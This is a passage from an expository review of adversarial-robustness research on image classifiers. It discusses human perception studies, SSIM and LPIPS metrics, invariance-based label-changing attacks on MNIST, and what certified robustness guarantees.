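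A worked example shows how SSIM can separate perturbations that L2 treats as equal. Take a window with an average brightness of 0.5, and change its pixels by a root mean square of 0.1 in each case, leaving out the small constants:

- Brightening every pixel by 0.1 lowers the brightness factor to 0.98 and leaves the other two at 1, so SSIM is 0.98.
- Adding random noise to a busy window, where the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, gives an SSIM of about 0.93.
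- Adding the same noise to a nearly flat window, with a standard deviation of 0.05, gives about 0.33.

An attacker can keep SSIM high for a perturbation of fixed L2 length by hiding it in busy texture or spreading it as a smooth shift in brightness, whereas using it to roughen flat areas lowers SSIM.

SSIM failed the same test as the norms, because just noticeable versions of the panda photograph had very different SSIM values depending on the kind of perturbation. The distance between the activations that the original and altered images produce in the last hidden layer of Inception V3 also varied widely. On the macaw, its median was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the PGD attack. That comparison is a little unfair to network-based measures, because Sen and colleagues built the attack against Inception V3, so it was bound to disturb that network's activations.

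Later researchers often use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It also passes both images through a trained network and compares the activations, but at several layers, weighted to match people's judgements about which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. Identical images have an LPIPS of 0, and higher values mean larger differences.

Measured image changes at customary perturbation budgets are small but hard to interpret. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbations of 8/255 had a mean LPIPS of 0.067 and a mean SSIM of 0.892. Resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, while cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. By LPIPS, the attack changed the picture about as much as a crop that few people would notice, although the paper reports that some attacked images looked altered on close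 inspection.

*RAID* (2025) is a set of attacked images for testing software that detects AI-generated pictures. Its mean LPIPS is 0.09 at a perturbation size of 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, while SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.47. *RAID* cautions that these metrics measure distortion, not whether people can see it, and avoids calling even the 8/255 images imperceptible.

The largest recent study with raters, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), supports that caution. It collected 34,600 ratings from 346 people, who each rated 50 untouched ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The alterations came from six attacks with no limit on how much they could change the pixels. Three recolour parts of the picture, and three redraw it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The researchers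 had invited 599 people, but many failed the tests for colour vision, comprehension or attention, and others dropped out.

People noticed all six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues had defined an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of altered and untouched images differed by at most 0.2 points, but the gaps ranged from 1.1 to 2.7. The two groups with the smallest gaps gave the untouched photographs lower ratings, averaging 0.59 and 0.72, against about 0.9 to 1.0 in the other groups. People who see subtle alterations begin to distrust real pictures too, which is another reason for a detection study to state its false alarm rate.

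The researchers then compared the ratings with automatic measures. When they combined eight measures of image quality and similarity into one ranking, the attack that ranked first had the lowest human ratings. They also analyzed 15 measures that score each altered image against its original. The most reliable, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation with human ratings above 0.3, and for three of the attacks the correlation was close to zero. This may be partly because people found nearly all the images from some attacks obviously altered, which left little variation for any measure to predict. Still, these results don't support replacing human raters with automatic measures.

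### Early evidence that labels survive

The studies so far asked people whether an image looked altered. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) instead asked people to read altered MNIST digits. Its attack, later known as the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), is designed to change few pixels. At each step it computes how each pixel affects the network's score for every class. It then picks the two pixels that together most raise the score of the chosen wrong class while lowering the others, and turns both fully white. The attack fooled the network 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the 784 pixels, or about 32.

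349 Mechanical Turk workers looked at images and answered whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. Workers read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They read 90% correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 pixels) had been changed, and 71% when more had been changed. A third experiment varied how much each pixel's value changed instead of how many pixels changed. People read the altered digits about as well as the originals as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three groups had 74, 184 and 203 members, or 461 in total, so some people must have taken part more than once.

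Participants in Papernot and colleagues' study reported which digit they saw, not whether they noticed the perturbations. Their answers show that the label usually survives this attack, even when it changes a hundred pixels. The paper describes the answers as evidence that people cannot perceive the perturbations, but a person can easily read a 7 while seeing 30 white specks around it.

The JSMA user study doesn't show that people's labels survive every change of a hundred pixels, because JSMA chooses pixels for their effect on a network. The attacked network had no special protection, and many of the pixels that sway such a network mean nothing to a reader. Someone who wanted to turn a 4 into a 9 would put the white pixels across the gap at the top.

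### Two attacks at the same distance

Sharif and colleagues compared attacks that try to keep the human label with attacks that try to change it, at about the same distance from the original. They ran three studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity, with 399 participants from the United States. In each study they divided people into three groups:

- One group saw untouched images.
- One saw images attacked to fool a network while looking unchanged to people.
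- One saw images attacked to mislead both the network and people.

Each person labelled 25 images by choosing one of ten classes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Nobody saw an original together with its altered version. Because the images were tiny, participants saw each at normal size and enlarged two and four times.

The design uses labels from separate groups to infer whether an image and its altered version look similar to people. If the groups give different labels, the two images certainly don't look similar to people. If they give the same label, the images probably look similar, but people might still see a difference that doesn't affect the class.

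The L0 study used 75 MNIST digits. To make the images that should look unchanged, Sharif and colleagues ran Papernot and colleagues' JSMA attack, which succeeded on 68 of the digits and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. To make the misleading images, a team member edited all 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, checking the network's predictions and changing as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35.

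The L2 and L-infinity studies each used 100 random CIFAR-10 photographs and used SSIM to steer the attack. In the L2 study, the attack started from an image at distance 6 from the original, with either high or low SSIM. It then followed the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, rescaling the perturbation to length 6 after each step. In the L-infinity study, each value could change by at most 0.1. After every PGD step, the researchers nudged the image to raise its SSIM for one group and lower it for the other.

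The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Distance | Images | Untouched | Attacked to look unchanged | Attacked to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity = 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits give the clearest result. JSMA changed slightly more pixels than the hand edits did, yet people read its digits as accurately as the originals. The hand edits gave the digits new labels. People chose the original label only 3% of the time, far below the 10% expected from guessing, and the most common answer was a different digit for all 75 images. They were nearly as confident as the people who saw untouched digits, with an average of 4.19 against 4.47.

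The results for photographs are harder to interpret. In both CIFAR-10 studies, people's confidence averaged about 3 for the misleading images, compared with more than 4.3 for untouched photographs. Many were evidently unsure what they were looking at and, like the raters of Gaziv and colleagues, could not decline to answer. Some of the lost accuracy therefore probably comes from pictures that had become unrecognisable without looking like another class. Even when SSIM was used to keep the images looking unchanged, the L-infinity attack, with a budget of 0.1, lowered accuracy from 91% to 79%.

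### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif and colleagues use these results to argue that any rule of the form "two images are similar if their distance is at most ε" can fail in two ways.

A small distance is not necessary for two images to look similar. The slightly shifted and rotated photographs still show a dog or a horse, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values differ from the originals, and in each photograph at least one value changes by 0.87 or more. Their L2 distance from the originals is over twice the distance at which the misleading CIFAR-10 images reduced accuracy to 57%. Attacks limited to a small distance miss them, and training on those attacks does not protect a model from these images.

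A small distance is sufficient for similarity if all pairs of images within it are similar. The hand-edited digits show that the distance Sharif and colleagues used is not sufficient. A smaller distance could be, since a distance of zero is. The researchers accept that lowering the distance might make it impossible to fool people, but add that it might also stop attacks on the network from working. However, networks without adversarial training fail at far smaller distances than these.

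High SSIM is also neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to show the same subject. The rotated horse has an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original. Sharif and colleagues show two pictures of different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, and a photograph of an actor that scores 0.95 against the original after another actor's face is swapped in. Adding plain noise to the same two originals changes neither the animal nor the person, but gives lower scores of 0.77 and 0.87.

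The way measures are combined determines which errors the combination can fix. A rule that accepts an altered image only when its L2 distance is small and its SSIM is high can exclude some images whose label has changed, but it still rejects the rotated dog, which fails the L2 test. A rule that accepts an image when either its L2 distance is small or it is a slight rotation accepts the dog, but it also accepts every label-changing image that passed the L2 test before. Fixing both errors requires combining both kinds of requirement, a problem the researchers leave open.

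They note that setting a separate threshold for each image, as they propose, would need an automatic method to work at scale, because otherwise people would have to judge every image. In the meantime, they recommend that researchers test similarity with human participants as well as formulas.

### How far the results reach

Each of Sharif and colleagues' studies used about one distance, so none of them shows how accuracy changes with distance. At an L2 distance of 6, people's accuracy on misleading images was 57%, but the study doesn't show whether accuracy starts to fall at 1 or at 5. The researchers chose 6 by trial because they found no accepted limit in earlier work, and they took the L-infinity distance of 0.1 from an earlier paper on attacks.

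Both CIFAR-10 distances are large by current standards. An L-infinity change of 0.1 is 25.5/255, more than three times the customary 8/255. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the RobustBench budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, it is about 28/255 per value. The results are therefore not evidence that people relabel CIFAR-10 images within today's budgets. The MNIST finding does apply directly to the distances researchers were using, because ordinary L0 attacks on MNIST also change about 35 pixels.

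The L2 figure probably also understates how much a change of length 6 can mislead people. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an L2 length of 5.54, so every image within the L-infinity budget of 0.1 is also within an L2 distance of 6. Yet people were right on only 36% of the misleading L-infinity images, compared with 57% of the misleading L2 images. The two studies used different photographs and different people, but a gap this large suggests that the L2 attack didn't find the most misleading images within its budget. That attack lowered SSIM, which makes an image look different from the original but doesn't push it toward any particular class.

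Sen and colleagues make the related criticism that thumbnails of 28 or 32 pixels are hard to recognise to begin with, and that in a photograph of normal size people would notice an alteration well before they changed their mind about what it showed. This is a good reason not to use labels to measure whether people notice a change. For a study of the labels themselves, the only concern is that results for thumbnails may not carry over to larger pictures.

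Borji's five-person pilot study comes closer to showing how accuracy changes with distance. Accuracy was 85% on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and 88% at an L2 distance of 2.5, then fell to 63% at 5, 37% at 8 and 9% at 12. The drop seems to begin between 2.5 and 5, which is above the L2 distance of 1.74 produced by changing every pixel value by 8/255. Each figure is based on about 20 judgements, and the 95% interval around the 63% runs from 42% to 84%.

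Borji also tried random noise of the same length. People got 81% right at a distance of 2.5, 50% at 5 and 44% at 8, but there were too few answers to distinguish these results from the others. Accuracy was much higher under Sharif and colleagues' high-SSIM attack, at 89% even at a distance of 6. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different answer options, but it fits the pattern in Sen and colleagues' work, where the kind of perturbation matters as much as its length.

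Because raters are expensive, Borji used a second network, which had played no part in making the images, as a stand-in for people. With random noise of length 8, the network was right 15% of the time and people 44%. On the altered photographs at length 16, the network was right 48.5% of the time and people 8%. A researcher who relied on the network would have underestimated how much random noise people can tolerate and overestimated how well they recognise the altered photographs.

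None of these labelling studies tested photographs at the customary L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the only evidence at that budget is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at EPFL where the audience saw images attacked within 8/255 and picked from a short list of classes. Most of them called a perturbed house a road and a perturbed sea a mountain, as did the model under attack. The researchers conclude that the customary budget can change what people see. If the account is right, ε*(x) is at most 8/255 for those two images. But the list of classes was short, the paper gives no count of the answers, and no separate group labelled the originals, so it is unclear how many people would have called the untouched house a house.

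## Handwritten digits: label changes inside certified budgets

Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited digits misled both people and an ordinary network. Robust models can instead fail by keeping their old answer when people change theirs. Handwritten digits give the clearest evidence of this because MNIST is the dataset on which researchers have trained classifiers to ignore the largest perturbations.

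### From unlimited changes to changes within a budget

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, with no limit on the size of the change. They built a reversible network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. One number per class serves as that class's score, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. On ImageNet, the resulting pictures looked much like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 classes. Its error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a common network.

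Tramèr and colleagues point out that defining invariance-based examples without a limit on perturbation size permits a trivial attack. If a classifier mistakes some untouched 8 for a 3, that 8 counts as an invariance-based example for every 3 the classifier gets right. Their own definition therefore also requires that the altered image lie within ε of the original and that people be able to name a new class for it.

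Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) show how robustness can produce such images, using a classifier that is easy to analyse. It turns every pixel black or white, with the cut at 0.5, before passing the image to a network. Almost all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one across the cut, and the classifier is very robust in L-infinity. The same cut also erases a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.4, which a person sees easily, so a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to people can become the same black-and-white picture.

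### The attack on one digit

Tramèr and colleagues' attack looks for a small change that gives a digit a new human label. Their worked example turns an 8 into a 3:

1. Take the training digits that are not 8s and make many copies of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. These adjustments should leave the label alone.
2. Choose the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Here it is a 3.
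3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5.
4. Split the marked pixels into groups with spectral clustering, a method that puts closely connected points together. Here there are three groups.
5. Apply every possible combination of the groups to the 8, which gives eight candidates.
6. Score each candidate with a network trained to generate digits, which estimates how likely the picture is as a member of the new class.

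One candidate still doesn't look like a 3. Another does, but it has unnecessary extra pixels at the bottom. A third looks like a 3 with only one group of pixels changed. Dropping the unnecessary groups halves the number of changed pixels on average. Successful examples changed 25.9 pixels on average, or 3.3% of the image, compared with about 35 in Sharif and colleagues' hand edits.

The L-infinity version doesn't need clustering, because the budget applies to each pixel separately. The researchers chose a target digit (a 1 always became a 7 or a 4), aligned a training example of that digit with the original, and moved the original towards the example as far as the budget allowed. With a budget of 0.3, a new stroke on a black background can reach a brightness of 0.3, while an erased white stroke fades to 0.7. With a budget of 0.4, the new stroke reaches 0.4 and the erased one fades to 0.6,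 so the old and new digits are closer in brightness.

The attack takes minutes per digit. It doesn't use any classifier's gradients, so researchers can collect human labels once and test any number of models on the same pictures, but the pictures are not the worst possible ones for any particular model.

### How many labels changed

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half unmodified and half drawn at random from the altered ones. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that kept each change within the budget. The table gives the share of alterations that changed the label under the 70% rule.

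| Altered digits | Automated attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, 25.9 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The raters were necessary because the researcher who made the hand edits at 0.3 knew what to look for, such as a faint 5 drawn over a 3. The researcher changed each digit until it seemed to belong to another class, but the raters agreed in only about a quarter of cases.

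The success rate also depends heavily on the search method. At 0.4, hand edits succeeded more than twice as often as the algorithm, so the algorithm's 37% badly understates how many digits have a label-changing perturbation of that size. For most MNIST digits, ε\*(x) is at most 0.4. It is unclear whether it is below 0.3 for most of them, since a better editor might have succeeded more than 26% of the time.

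Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier paper may explain why the published L0 counts are inconsistent. Its text gives 48 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 100, but its table gives 55% changed. For L-infinity at 0.3, the text gives 14 changed labels and the table gives 21%.

The larger numbers probably come from counting the most common answer as the label, the rule Tramèr and colleagues used to choose pictures for testing models. Their model results are consistent with sets of 55 and 21 pictures. For instance, one model's labels matched people's on 33% of the pictures at 0.3, which is 7 out of 21, but no whole number out of 14 gives 33%. If this explanation is right, the automated success rates under the 70% rule were 48% and 14%. The 88% is more certain, because the paper states that at least 70% of raters agreed on each of those digits.

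Another weakness is the small number of raters per picture. Forty people each rated 50 altered digits, giving 2,000 judgements. If the same people covered every set, each of the 300 automated pictures received fewer than seven judgements on average, and fewer still if the hand-made ones are included. With six raters, 70% agreement requires five people, so a single answer can decide the outcome.

### Whether models follow people to the new label

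Tramèr and colleagues then ran six classifiers on the images that people now labeled differently. Two were adversarially trained. ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", scores each class by how well a model of that class can reproduce the image, and Binary-ABS does the same after turning the pixels black or white. L0 Sparse filters the image with a Fourier transform to remove isolated changes. The sixth was an undefended ResNet-18.

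In the table, "Keeps original label" is ordinary robust accuracy, and "Agrees with people" is the share of relabelled pictures on which the model gives the new human label.

| Model | L-infinity 0.3: keeps original label | L-infinity 0.3: agrees with people | L0: keeps original label | L0: agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
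| Adversarial training, L2 of 2 | 1% | 5% | 40% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 63% | 47% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 43% | 58% |
| L0 Sparse | 8% | 19% | 45% | 38% |

The two models with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 matched people's labels on none of the 21 relabelled digits. At 0.4, Binary-ABS had 60% robust accuracy but matched people's labels only 8% of the time. These models had learned to be insensitive to changes of this size, including those that turn one digit into another.

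The L0 results fit the pattern less well. ABS was slightly more robust than the L2-trained model but agreed with people more than twice as often. The comparison with an undefended network also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the L0 pictures, slightly less than ABS (58%) and the L-infinity-trained model (56%). The 2020 paper gives the same figures for those two models but 80% for its undefended network, so its conclusion that every robust model does much worse than an undefended one rests partly on the change of baseline.

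In a more controlled test, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design, varying only the L-infinity training budget from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the budget grew, and even budgets below 0.1 reduced it somewhat. Ordinary robustness dropped sharply beyond the training budget. A network trained at 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under attacks of 0.3 but only 7% under attacks of 0.4. But the harmful invariance extended past the training budget, and networks trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended network on label-changing perturbations of 0.3 and above.

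### What a certificate guarantees

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, whereas a certified defence guarantees a lower limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained the model that Tramèr and colleagues tested. Their method, CROWN-IBP, builds on interval bound propagation, which bounds the values that each unit in a network could take for any image within the budget.

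For a layer with weights W and offsets b, whose inputs lie within r of a centre c, the bounds are

lowest = W·c − |W|·r + b  
highest = W·c + |W|·r + b

Suppose two pixels have values 0.6 and 0.5, and the budget lets each change by up to 0.4. A unit that computes twice the first pixel minus the second then lies between −0.5 and 1.9. If the network replaces negative values with zero, the range becomes 0 to 1.9, which feeds into the next layer. The method ends with a lower bound on how far the correct class's score exceeds each other class's score. If all nine bounds are positive, no image within the budget can change the answer. The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method treats units as independent even when they depend on the same pixels, but they never leave out a possible value.

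Zhang and colleagues trained the network to make these bounds favourable, adding a tighter but slower bound early in training to keep it stable. Their best MNIST network had a verified error of 12.06% at a budget of 0.4, meaning the bounds did not guarantee the right answer for that share of test digits. A strong PGD attack caused errors on 9.47%. The true error rate, counted by the original labels, must lie between these two figures.

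Tramèr and colleagues describe the model they downloaded as certified for 87% of test digits at a budget of 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated pictures at that budget, the model gave the original MNIST label 96% of the time and matched people's labels 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made pictures, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

These results follow from how often each attack changed the human label. The automated attack changed it for 37 digits out of 100, so a model that always keeps the original label would be right on about 63. The hand edits changed 88%, which leaves 12%. The certified network's predictions were as stable as its certificate guaranteed, but they were wrong because the original label was no longer correct. Tramèr and colleagues compare 12% to chance, but the network was consistently giving the digit's original label,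 not guessing.

The certificate proves that, for 87% of test digits x with label y, the model returns y for every x′ within 0.4 of x. To conclude that the model is 87% accurate under attack, one also needs people to label every such x′ as y. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, write this step out as a theorem. They show that a model's accuracy on images perturbed within ε is never below the share of original images on which it is both correct and certified. The theorem has two conditions:

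- Images with different true labels must be at least 2ε apart.
- The true label must stay the same everywhere within ε of each image.

The proof uses the second condition to replace the true label of x + δ with the true label of x. Without it, the guarantee covers only whether the model's answer stays the same. Mangal and colleagues call the requirements a "mild assumption" and argue that the second is feasible when classes are far enough apart. That means some labelling rule satisfies it, but people may not label by that rule. For MNIST at 0.4, the hand edits violate the second condition for 88% of the digits. The first condition also fails, because the closest training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart and the theorem requires 0.8.

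A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on those hand-edited digits, and robust accuracy would count each change as an error. At a budget of 0.4, its robust accuracy on that sample could be no more than 12%. If the 50 digits are typical of MNIST, about 88% of digits have label-changing perturbations within that budget, while the network is certified on 87%. At least 75% of digits would then be in both groups, and for each of these the certificate guarantees that the model is wrong about some image that people can read.

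Mangal and colleagues still defend certification within Lp budgets. They argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to people" and that a second network used as a judge could be fooled too. They also accept that a model shouldn't keep its answer when a perturbation changes what an image means. Their arguments make a good case for certifying small budgets, where the theorem's conditions are plausible, but don't justify a budget of 0.4 on MNIST. Evaluating at the customary budget of 0.3 is not a complete safeguard either, because Zhang and colleagues got their best verified error at that budget (7.02%) by training at 0.4.

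### Features that are too robust

The best network certified at 0.4 misread only 2.17% of ordinary test digits, though a model that ignores label-changing perturbations might be expected to do badly on them. Tramèr and colleagues explain this in two parts.

First, the training data must allow such a model to fit. If two training digits with different labels lay within ε of each other, a model that was constant within ε of both would get one wrong. MNIST has no such pairs at ε = 0.4. Its digits are so tidy that the data lacks images between the classes.

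The model must also generalise to digits it hasn't seen, which requires features that predict the label in the dataset, survive large perturbations and aren't the ones people use. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as one such feature. In MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and perturbations of 0.4 barely affect it. In handwriting generally, it should be only weakly related to whether a digit is an 8, since people write with both thin and thick pens.

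They then construct a toy classification task in which the effect can be calculated. A coin flip z, either +1 or −1, sets the class, and each input has d + 2 features:

- x₁ = z/2. People go by the sign of this feature alone.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- x₃ to x_(d+2) are random numbers with mean z/√d and variance k.

In the wider world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual cases. The model represents this by lowering k to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.01, x₂ matches the class 99.5% of the time.

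If a trainer uses an L-infinity budget of 0.99, a classifier that relies on x₁, as people do, fails completely, because the attacker can move x₁ from 0.5 to below zero while the trainer keeps the old label. A classifier that relies on x₂ keeps its answer, since reversing x₂ takes a change of 1. Its robust accuracy is 99.5%, and the remaining errors come from a little label noise that the researchers add. Adversarial training therefore favours x₂. An attacker who then shifts x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 changes the label people would give but not the model's prediction, so the model's agreement with people under attack falls to zero.

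The toy model proves that such features can exist and that using them can increase robust accuracy. The evidence that MNIST has some is that the certified network's guarantee holds on test digits it never trained on. Tramèr and colleagues also use the toy task to explain why ordinary networks are too sensitive. They claim that the most accurate classifier relies on the many faint features from x₃ onwards, but this is doubtful. As they define the task, x₁ completely determines the class and the label noise is unrelated to the other features, so the most accurate classifier uses x₁ alone.

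### Two attempts at a remedy

If x₂ shouldn't matter, a trainer can randomise it in the training data so that the model has to rely on x₁. This is data augmentation, or training on altered copies whose labels are known to stay the same. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST by letting the attacker rotate and shift each digit slightly before adding the L-infinity perturbation. For each digit, they drew 10 random rotations and shifts, ran 40 steps of PGD on each and trained on the most damaging result.

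With augmentation, high robust accuracy became harder to reach as the budget grew. This is a good sign because, at large budgets, a model can raise its score by giving answers that people consider wrong. The augmented models' labels for the altered digits also matched people's more often, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one. The test was also favourable to augmentation, which uses the same kinds of rotations and shifts as the attack.

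*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* tested a more direct approach, training on label-changing pictures, with 500 from Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm for training and 100 hand-made ones for testing. The table gives the results for a small network under several kinds of training.

| Training | Clean digits | PGD attack at 0.3 | Agrees with people on label-changing digits |
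|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing digits with automatic labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of attacked digits together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Automatic labels are unreliable because the algorithm often fails to change what people see. Even the L0 version succeeds only about half the time, so a program will mislabel many pictures whether it assigns the old label or the intended new one. Training the standard network further with automatic labels reduced its accuracy on clean digits to 7.9%.

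Training on both kinds with human labels gave the best compromise, but it didn't remove the conflict. Compared with adversarial training alone, the network lost about 10 points against PGD and gained 13 on the label-changing digits, where it still fell short of the standard network's 80%. The researchers calculate that the combined training gives the highest overall accuracy if between 43% and 90% of the attacked pictures are label-changing, a mixture few defenders would expect. The experiment was also small and unstable, and a different stopping point gave 87% and 76%.

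Training cannot satisfy both aims when a label-changing digit lies within 0.3 of the original in L-infinity distance. The model would have to assign that digit its new label while assigning the old label to every image within 0.3 of the original. Digits from the L0 attack avoid this contradiction because their changed pixels move by more than 0.5, which puts them outside the L-infinity budget.

### Whether the result extends beyond digits

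Tramèr and colleagues say that MNIST is an unusual dataset. They chose it because in 2020 it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust models. They expected the same conflict to appear on other images once models for those images became more robust.

The numbers for handwritten digits can't be carried over to photographs. A budget of 0.4 is 102/255, almost 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The attack can't be carried over either, because it depends on pixel comparisons between images being meaningful. Rotating and resizing a 3 can bring its pixels close to those of an 8, but no small rotation does the same for photographs of a truck and a cat.

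The reasoning behind the certificate result still applies to photographs, because it doesn't depend on what the images show. Certificates and robust accuracy scores refer to the original labels, so they measure agreement with people only where people would still give the perturbed image its original label. How much this matters depends on ε\*(x) for photographs and on how many of them the models classify the same way under perturbation. Zhang and colleagues could certify only about a third of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, so in 2019 few guarantees could have conflicted with people's labels. Robust models have improved a good deal since then, so the question matters more now.

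Scoring changed pictures by their old labels makes the MNIST certificate overstate how robust its model is. On photographs, the same scoring may also make models look worse than they are. Bartoldson and colleagues reach this conclusion about robust accuracy after finding that CIFAR-10 images that fool the best networks often fool people too.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence about photographs. The researchers took four ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by two of the classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. On pictures made with a given classifier, that classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least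 85% of the time.

The figure near 50% is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Two models label each picture differently, and people could choose only between those two labels, so exactly one of the two models matches each response. The average across the four models therefore has to be 50%, and the result shows only that no model was clearly closer to people than the others. The results for 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures are better evidence. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

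This gap shows that current robust models' class boundaries differ from people's, but it doesn't show that robust training caused the difference. The pictures also have no originals from which to measure a perturbation, so the study gives no estimate of ε\*(x) for photographs.

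## Why attacks on robust models add features of another class

The attack that Tramèr and colleagues used on handwritten digits doesn't work on photographs, but attacking robust classifiers is another way to find perturbations that change the label people give. When an attacker runs PGD with a large budget against an ordinary classifier, the result usually looks like the original photograph with grain added. The same attack on an adversarially trained classifier tends to add features of another class.

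*On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2020) illustrates this with a CIFAR-10 bird and the target class "ship". As the allowed perturbation grows, the attack on the robust network gradually turns the bird into something like a ship, while the attack on the ordinary network leaves a noisy bird. This does not establish whether people would call the altered bird a ship. In most of this research, the researchers judged the images themselves and did not ask raters.

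### One strong feature and many weak ones

The difference between the two attacks is easiest to follow in a task simple enough to solve by hand. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised one to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Sravanti Addepalli and colleagues then used it in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* to explain why attacks on robust models look as they do. Each input has a class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

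- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_(d+1) are random numbers with mean αy and variance 1, where α is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 0.03, the strong feature x₁ gives the right class 95% of the time, while the sign of any single weak feature gives it only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all the weak features shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.03, three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

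Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it favours the average of the weak features. An attacker who can change each feature by 2α, or 0.06, shifts every weak feature toward the opposite class. The average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on unaltered inputs is right at most 19% of the time under this attack.

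Roughly, a feature helps under adversarial training only if its average shift towards the right class is larger than the budget. A weak feature's average shift is 0.03, which a change of 0.06 reverses to −0.03. The average shift of x₁ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which the same change reduces to 0.84. The robust classifier therefore ignores the weak features and returns the sign of x₁. It is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, for any budget below 1.

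Now suppose the attacker has a budget slightly above 1. An attack on the ordinary classifier moves all 10,000 weak features by that amount and leaves x₁ unchanged. An attack on the robust classifier pushes x₁ past zero and leaves the weak features unchanged. If people judge the class by x₁, they change their label only for the attack on the robust classifier, even though the other perturbation is 100 times as large in L2.

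Addepalli and colleagues write the attack on the robust classifier as a change of 2α to x₁. With these numbers, that moves x₁ from 1 to 0.94, which changes neither the classifier's answer nor a person's. Their calculation gives the direction of the attack, but the label changes only at a budget of about 1, far larger than the budget that breaks the ordinary classifier.

The explanation also assumes that people rely on x₁. The task doesn't require this, and the weak features predict the class better. In Tramèr and colleagues' toy task, adversarial training at a large budget favours a feature that people ignore. Adversarial training selects features that stay predictive under perturbations within the budget, and researchers have to check whether people use the same features for each kind of image.

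### From the toy task to neural networks

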